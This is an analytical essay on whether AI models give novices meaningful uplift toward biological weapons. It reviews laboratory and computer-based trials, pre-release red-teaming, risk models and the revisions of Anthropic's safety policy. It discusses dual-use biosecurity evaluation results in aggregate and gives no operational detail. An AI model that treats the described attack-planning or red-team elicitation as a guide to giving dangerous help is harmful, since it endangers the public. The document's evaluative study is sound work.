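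The trial is more useful than the studies of 2023 and 2024 because its participants had to do the work, not just describe it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design. An industry that wanted to exaggerate the danger would not have welcomed the result.

Other laboratory studies have been much smaller or shorter. Hong and colleagues include in this group *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), and a pilot by Anthropic. If 76 people per group were too few to measure a moderate effect, ten or so are also too few. Such pilots are mainly useful for planning a larger trial.

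### Tests on a computer and on paper

The results are very different when novices only have to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Calvin Zhang at Scale AI, involved 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and switched between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either with or without models, usually on a single programming or design task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

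The summary reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. The gain is still large, and its interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above one. Scores improved on seven of the eight sets, and these are some of the results:

| Problem set | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts with internet only |
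|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| One programming task | 17% | 78% | No comparison |
| Long virology design problem | 58% | 53% | No comparison |

The comparison with experts is not entirely fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and many novices had far longer. Even so, the experts did better than the novices with models on another set, about molecular biology. Some participants found questions from two of the sets posted online, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology design problem.

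Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for expertise and tacit knowledge. Their evidence supports this for expertise that someone can demonstrate on a computer. It doesn't show that the same novices could do the work in a laboratory, which the researchers call an urgent open question. Taken alone, the comparison with experts suggests a greater danger than the study can support.

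Amazon tested planning, which is closer to what an attacker would do than answering exam questions but leaves out carrying out the plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a model Amazon had not yet released, some had only ordinary internet search, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced.

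The researchers had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans did not. The specialists estimated that biological plans written with the model's help had, on average, about a 7 percent chance of reaching release and under a 3 percent chance of causing mass casualties. These figures are opinions, because nobody carried out any of the plans. Amazon was testing its own product, but it reported a bad result for radiological weapons and said that it had strengthened the safeguards. The radiological result also supports Hersman and Nelson's demand for separate tests of each kind of weapon.

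Developers also ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from a model before release. Transformer reports that Google and Anthropic did this with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and generally found that the models sped up experts' research but confused novices. The models agreed too readily, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgment. Anthropic's earlier trials with novices, on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to strengthen safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

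The Hindustan Times reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was saying Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. This claim is about the model's own ability, and the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that a novice using the model would do equally well.

### Why the results differ

The Active Site trial only partly supports the explanation that models supply knowledge but laboratory work needs skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and a paragraph can't. But models helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and judgment by eye, and least with assembling DNA, which depends on exact information. People who used models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were correct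 about as often as the other group's because the models often gave the wrong sequences and supplies.

This counts partly against Lentzos and colleagues, who treat practical skill as the barrier that text cannot lower. It fits better with Jasper Götting's view of tacit knowledge. In 2025 his group designed a test of virology troubleshooting to probe hands-on knowledge, and OpenAI's o3 surprisingly outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Still, only one task in the trial showed a clear benefit, so the pattern is weak evidence.

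Novices also find it hard to judge a model's answers. An expert can spot a wrong suggestion and ask a better question, while a beginner may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. In the computer study, models working alone scored 49 percent on the molecular biology questions, while novices who used models scored 25 percent. In the laboratory, the people who used models most did no better at cell culture than the others, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People might do better with more practice than the four hours of training everyone received before the trial.

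If about 95 percent of people fail a task with or without a model's help, the model could bring many of them much closer to success without changing the final count. In the cell culture task, more than half of the internet group succeeded without a model, which surprised the researchers and left enough successes to compare. The intermediate steps are also informative because more people complete them.

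The materials that researchers give participants can also affect the results. In the long virology problem, where models gave no advantage, every participant received the published paper that described the method. Models might have helped participants find the paper, but the test only required them to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues think this likely explains the result. That is plausible, but the missing instructions and some refusals by the models could also have contributed.

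### What the studies leave out

Each of these experiments covers only part of what determines whether an attempt would succeed. The Active Site trial provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies, and treated the tasks separately, so no participant had to carry a project through from start to finish. Amazon's participants had to plan how to obtain materials and release the agent, but Amazon chose the agent and target for them. None of the studies examines whether anyone would want to make an attempt.

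In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the companies' different capability thresholds into a common standard based on expected harm. They divided a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover the choice of agent, planning, and part of the laboratory work. Researchers have no agreed way to test what a model adds to preparing or releasing the agent, the stages with the highest potential consequences. Hailey Wingo's worry about help with planning a release therefore concerns a stage for which there is almost no evidence.

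Anterola and colleagues calculated a provisional standard for cyberattacks but refused to give one for biology because the evidence was too thin. They did not even use illustrative values for the number of attempts or the harm from each. Their refusal counts against the claim that uplift studies have already measured the risk.

They also correct a simplification that both sides make. Multiplying the chances of success at every stage, as in the five-step argument that Mauroni borrows from Leitenberg, is right only when each stage has a single route. If an attacker could obtain a material by either of two independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36 percent. A calculation that includes only one route therefore underestimates the attacker's chances. An AI model might help just by pointing out another route, but no published trial has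 tested that.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti tried to supply the missing numbers. He limited his model to one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, and left out states and agents such as anthrax that don't spread between people. The yearly chance of an epidemic comes from multiplying five quantities:

number of people × share able to make the virus × share not stopped beforehand × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release starts an epidemic

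The expected number of deaths per year is this result multiplied by the likely death toll, for which he used a central figure of 2.5 million.

He made separate estimates for three groups of people. The "with AI" columns assume a future model that teaches laboratory skills and helps to plan an attack, and they assume that nobody has taken precautions:

| Group | Number of people | Able now | Able with AI | Would try, per million a year, now | Would try, per million a year, with AI |
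|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by such a person rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are central results from simulations, so multiplying the inputs does not reproduce them. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

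Almost all of the increase comes from the large groups. Raising the share of science graduates with the ability by ten percentage points adds two million capable people, more than thirteen times the number of biologists with doctorates. A modest uplift therefore produces a large rise in the modelled risk because it applies to so many people. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the share of people in the two larger groups who would try. That assumption is reasonable if people are more willing to attempt something that looks feasible, as Zawahiri's memorandum suggests, but no experiment supports it. Without the doubling, the increase would be a little over half as large.

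The laboratory half of his threshold would be met if a randomized trial showed that AI enabled ten percentage points more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the Active Site trial, the largest plausible gain was about seven points, and participants did a simplified version of the work with a harmless virus and free supplies. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached this half of the threshold. The other half requires experts to judge that plans written with AI are satisfactory. Amazon's graders used a different scale, but their ratings for biology were not close to success.

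Even if a trial crossed the threshold, the conclusion would depend on how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million able biologists, or about one attempt a century from the 30,000 he counts. He based his figures on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of crime and disaster, surveys and interviews. The absence of attacks can't confirm them, because it only sets an upper limit on the rate of attempts. Even using Matt Sharkey's larger estimate of the number of skilled Americans, that limit is more than a hundred times Righetti's figure.

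An unrealistic base rate can greatly inflate a threat estimate. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) estimated how likely each step in a model's instructions was to work, multiplied the estimates and weighted the result by the casualties in past attacks. A small open model scored about 19 expected casualties per incident for the nerve agent sarin. They then multiplied by 30, the number of mass murders in 2017, to reach 568 expected casualties a year. This assumes that every mass murderer would follow a chatbot's sarin recipe. If one person a decade did so, the estimate would be about two casualties a year.

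Kim and Potluri call their scores order-of-magnitude estimates, meant partly for comparing safeguards, and the scores may be useful for that. The chance of success is also uncertain. For anthrax, their method gave about 1 percent, while two specialists who read the instructions put it at 16.5 percent.

Righetti handles the same problem more carefully. His 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 percent to 13 percent. He also asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, close to his. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers were working from his report and framework, so they could share any mistakes in it. Uplift research is also a small field, and Righetti was one of the two senior authors on the Active Site trial.

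His report is still an important improvement on the 2006 federal assessment in that its few inputs are all public, and anyone can change them on a website and see the result. A critic who thinks almost nobody would attempt such an attack can enter a lower number and see the risk fall in proportion. The method doesn't settle the argument about probability, but it shows that considering the whole chain, as Peppin and colleagues demand, leads back to the question of intent that divided officials and their critics after 2001.

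Trials can't answer that question, because researchers cannot recruit people who want to cause an epidemic. The relevant evidence comes from police work and intelligence, which developers mostly cannot see. Anthropic acknowledged when it released Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors," partly because its access to information was restricted.

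## How fast the threat changes and whether priorities can be revised

An uplift study tests the models its participants used, and developers replace those models within months. A reassuring result about AI therefore goes out of date much faster than a reassuring intelligence report did in 2005. Developers still have to choose safeguards before better evidence arrives, and it matters whether they can revise those choices later.

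### Why a reassuring result expires

Gupta and colleagues note that RAND's reassuring study of attack planning covered models "as of summer 2023." It was already dated when it appeared months later. The Active Site laboratory trial has the same weakness, because its participants used the leading models of mid-2025 and the results came out in February 2026, two months after OpenAI warned about its newer GPT-5.2.

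That same month, Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, called the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Suppose that the models tested in a trial add nothing to beginners' success rate, that each later generation adds four percentage points, and that a new generation arrives every four months. If the trial takes eight months to run and publish, it would report no uplift when current models added eight points. Four months later the gain would be 12 points, above the ten that Righetti proposed as part of a threshold for severe harm. Real progress might be slower, or might not improve beginners' laboratory work at all, but the trial alone could not rule this pattern out.

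Some findings from a trial last longer because they are about people, such as beginners' difficulty in judging a model's advice and the small share who finish the tasks with the internet alone. A better model may get around those obstacles, but researchers now know to check for them.

Alarming results also stay valid longer than reassuring ones, because newer models are usually at least as capable as those tested. If the 2025 trial had found a large gain, nobody would have needed to repeat it in 2026 to justify continued concern. Even unbiased testing will therefore increase concern more easily than reduce it.

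### How quickly models have improved

OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent in 2025 on a virology troubleshooting test designed by Jasper Götting's group, twice the expert virologists' average. By February 2026 Anthropic said its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show whether the next model is better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested that spring, scored near the top of many of the company's tests, according to *Section 2* of an independent summary of its safety report.

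Once models saturate the existing tests, the rate of change becomes harder to measure, just when it matters most. Testers can write harder questions or rely on specialists, but specialists take time. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment depends on labor-intensive tests. The latest automated test the group knew of for the most serious biological threshold dated from May 2026, and several models had followed by the time of the review.

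Anthropic's judgments give a rough idea of how fast the threat changes. In February 2025 it decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stronger biological safeguards. About 16 months later it struggled to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached a second, much higher threshold. These are one company's judgments, and it changed its definitions in between. They also concern what models can do, which has improved much faster than beginners' demonstrated performance in a laboratory.

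### The warnings of the 2000s

Skeptics have heard many forecasts that biology is about to become easy. In 2005, for example, Gerald Epstein claimed that biotechnology would "inevitably" put weapons within terrorists' reach.

Those warnings had a basis in fact. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and in 2005 American researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Experts could do things that had been impossible a decade earlier, but no sign followed that terrorists could do them too. The forecasters were right about the science but have so far been wrong about how quickly it would spread to people who wanted to use it for harm.

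People who warn about AI could be making the same mistake when they treat a model's score as a measure of what its users can do. They reply that earlier advances made trained scientists more capable, whereas a chatbot may replace some of the training. That difference would be important, and researchers can check whether it is real by repeating one laboratory trial, with the same tasks and the same kind of participants, for each new generation of models.

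If scores on written tests keep rising while about 5 percent of beginners finish the core tasks in repeated trials, the comparison with the 2000s will look right. A steady rise in beginners' success, especially at the steps where Aum Shinrikyo failed, would set AI apart. A single trial in 2025 cannot show which of these is happening, however well designed. Further trials would cost a few million dollars each, by the rough estimate made earlier, and the large companies can afford that.

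Warnings about AI would differ from the earlier biodefense warnings in a second way if they could turn out to be wrong. Epstein wrote "inevitably" without giving a date, so no period without an attack could refute him. Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points is easier to test, because a trial result can fall short of it. Developers' statements that a model is close to helping novices fall in between. They concern the near future, but the companies seldom say what result would lead them to withdraw the warning.

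The record of misuse could also help in revising priorities. If AI is making biology accessible to newcomers, AI companies should start to find untrained people making real progress toward a weapon. The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 do not show this.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The company reversed the burden of proof in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Since then it has had to make a positive case that a model is far enough below a threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model might have crossed the threshold, which has much the same effect as finding that it has.

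Anthropic first used the standard to strengthen biological safeguards in May 2025, writing that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its tests ranged from virology questions to trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Anthropic said it wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. OpenAI reasoned similarly that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

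Anthropic changed the language of its policy in 2026, and the policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons and much more capable attackers.

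| Date | Model | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stronger safeguards unnecessary |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards as a precaution, threshold unresolved |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High level as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First threshold probably crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At the first threshold, below the second |
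| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | At the first threshold, below the second |

Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having the first level of capability. This is a decision about safeguards, and it is weaker than a finding that beginners can now make weapons. The company later handled Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way.

The standard is attractive when a mistake could be catastrophic and the tests are poor. Its flaw is that ignorance alone can trigger the safeguards, because a developer can no longer show that a model is harmless once it passes all the easy tests. Anthropic says it has reached this "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where it can't make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is either low or high.

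Anthropic has not automatically applied the standard to every new model. It decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need it. It also judged, though it was uncertain, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop weapons. Sonnet 5 was newer than some more capable models, so the judgment depended on the model's capability rather than its release date.

The second threshold has been harder to judge. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that both fell below this threshold but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under a strict application of the "cannot rule out" standard, a case that close might have counted as crossing the threshold.

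The difference may be reasonable, because a false alarm at the second threshold would be more expensive. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure models at that level against well-staffed attackers, including by protecting the weights (the numbers that make up the model). But the difference also means that a developer may resolve uncertainty in its own favor when precautions become expensive, which is the opposite of threat inflation. Anthropic still put broad biology filters on Fable 5 despite the verdict on the second threshold.

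### The one percent doctrine

Critics could compare this standard with a rule attributed to Vice President Cheney. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Cheney stated the rule in November 2001, after officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind writes that the rule guided much of what the administration did later, including the invasion of Iraq.

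Cheney's rule and the "cannot rule out" standard both allow action on an unconfirmed possibility. They also make the alarm hard to refute, because it is usually impossible to prove that a risk is below one percent or that a model could never help with a bioweapon.

Expected-value reasoning and the one percent doctrine treat small probabilities differently. Suppose a measure would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. If the chance of that loss is one percent, the measure is worth up to $10 billion. Someone who treats the loss as certain would pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times too much. The doctrine therefore does the most damage when the response is expensive and dangerous in itself, as a war is, and the least when the response is cheap, since a $100 million precaution would be justified either way.

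AI developers have so far used their standard to justify refusals, filters and protection of their models' weights. These measures burden biologists and cost the companies money, but unlike the war in Iraq, they can be undone, since a company could switch off a filter within a month. Anthropic also aimed its 2025 protections at a narrow class of requests, mainly for extended, multi-step help toward a weapon, not single facts that are easy to find.

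The comparison is still useful as a warning about possible future responses. A reason that justifies a filter may not justify a long delay in releasing a useful model, a ban on open-weight models or military action against a suspected laboratory. If governments adopt the phrase "cannot rule out," they will need to weigh how likely the threat is and how much harm their response would do, while a company choosing a filter can more safely leave both vague.

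### Why biodefense priorities persisted

The Justice Department announced in August 2008 that it believed Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters. The announcement should have raised doubts about a program that people had associated with foreign terrorists from the start. But according to Sell and Watson's figures, civilian biodefense funding, excluding BioShield, rose by about 7 percent between 2008 and 2013, roughly in line with inflation.

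Funding for individual programs changed in ways the total doesn't show. Outside BioShield, funding for programs aimed solely at biological attacks fell from $615 million to $517 million over those five years, while BioWatch's funding rose from $78 million to $115 million despite its false alarms. BioShield's original funding had an end date, which gave Congress an occasion to reconsider the threat. When Congress renewed the program in 2013, it suggested $2.8 billion for the next five years, the same yearly rate as before, although the administration asked for only $250 million for the first year.

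The government had defensible reasons for keeping its existing priorities. Most of the money also served other purposes, and the case against Ivins did not show that foreign terrorists had lost interest. But the case suggested that a trained person with access to a laboratory was a more realistic attacker than officials had assumed. In 2010 President Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous pathogens, including closer checks on the people who handled them. The government learned from the case, but mainly by adding a protection to the existing ones.

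Officials were better at dropping particular tools, such as the automated version of BioWatch, than at lowering the priority of bioterrorism. Health agencies eventually put influenza first, but that took more than a decade.

### Changes that AI developers have made

AI developers revise their frameworks much more often. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy, several of which loosened parts of it. To tell whether evidence or competition led to a change, it helps to ask whether the company would have made it without competitors.

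The clearest case of reconsidering a danger on its merits concerns AI models that copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated this ability as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made the ability a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing, because it no longer thought the levels it had first chosen required ASL-3 protection. This shows that a developer can lower a priority, but the case did not involve biology, and the reason was a change in Anthropic's analysis, not a published experiment. OpenAI also lowered a priority in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks.

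Some rules changed because they were awkward to follow. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the normal interval between its full tests from three months to six, so that testers could spend more time on each round. The last round under the old rule had been three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Longer intervals may produce better tests, but they also mean that a reassuring result goes longer before anyone rechecks it.

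In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. A company spokesperson told Obsolete, a publication about AI, that the 2023 policy was "outdated."

A change that took effect the same month is harder to classify. On May 14, 2025, days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people the standard's security measures had to stop. The company argued that a biological disaster was more likely if many people found a way around the safeguards of a public model than if one employee stole it. The argument is plausible and might have convinced a company without competitors. But the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it came into force. Critics of biodefense may also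 point out that, if the FBI was right, the anthrax letters came from an insider.

Changes to the safeguards themselves are better evidence of learning. Anthropic corrected the first biology filters on Fable 5 in response to a mistake that it could measure and that its customers had noticed. It concluded that the filters had been stopping the wrong people, not that biological weapons mattered less.

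### The February 2026 rewrite

Competition played the largest part in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had originally committed to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from more demanding ones that it recommended to the whole industry but could not promise to follow alone.

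Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen." It was therefore acting on an expected danger from competition before the evidence was available, much as it had acted on an expected danger from biology in 2025.

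Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its tests were ambiguous. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not make a strong public case while it was unsure whether its own models had crossed it. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and thought no company could provide the strongest protections without government help.

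An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. The employee pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defense of the company's consistency, but it also means the earlier promise to pause was weaker than many readers had believed.

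Anthropic's new policy still promises some delays, but they apply to models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic will hold back such a model if the company has a clear lead, or if its own protections fall short and it can confirm that all of its serious competitors have strong ones. Neither promise depends on the biological thresholds. The company can also pause at other times.

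Anterola and colleagues argue that this pressure affects the whole industry. Developers' thresholds are hard to compare, so one company can adopt a weaker threshold while claiming to meet similar commitments, and its rivals then feel pressure to follow. OpenAI considers other companies' behavior when it assesses the risk that its own models add, and Google DeepMind says its framework will reduce risk to society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check.

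Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar ones, and some companies later adopted comparable biological filters. The 2026 policy also commits Anthropic to seriously try to match any rival's significantly better protection if it comes at a comparable cost.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its second biological threshold. The February version covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new version, a model must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred, so that a well-funded team would not need one. This sets a higher bar for the model's ability but a lower one for harm, which now has to be only comparable to that of COVID-19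 or worse.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold, even though it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This sounds close to the ability described in the February version, but that version also required a much larger disaster, so outsiders can't tell whether the new wording changed the result. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its judgment under both versions whenever it changes a threshold, as statisticians do when they change how they measure unemployment.

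None of these revisions weakened the main biological safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if it concluded the model had not passed the threshold. In its 2026 policy, the company says it will maintain or improve those protections and that later measures will be at least as robust. The safeguards thus became harder to remove, even though competition led Anthropic to loosen its promise to pause.

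A developer that wanted to be able to lower the priority would have to decide in advance what evidence would justify it. One null result would not be enough, because it would not apply to the next model. The developer could instead promise to narrow its filters for beginners if three successive generations of models, tested without safeguards in the same laboratory trial, each raised beginners' success by less than a stated amount. Each trial would also have to be large enough to detect that amount, since otherwise the developer could meet the condition by running small trials.
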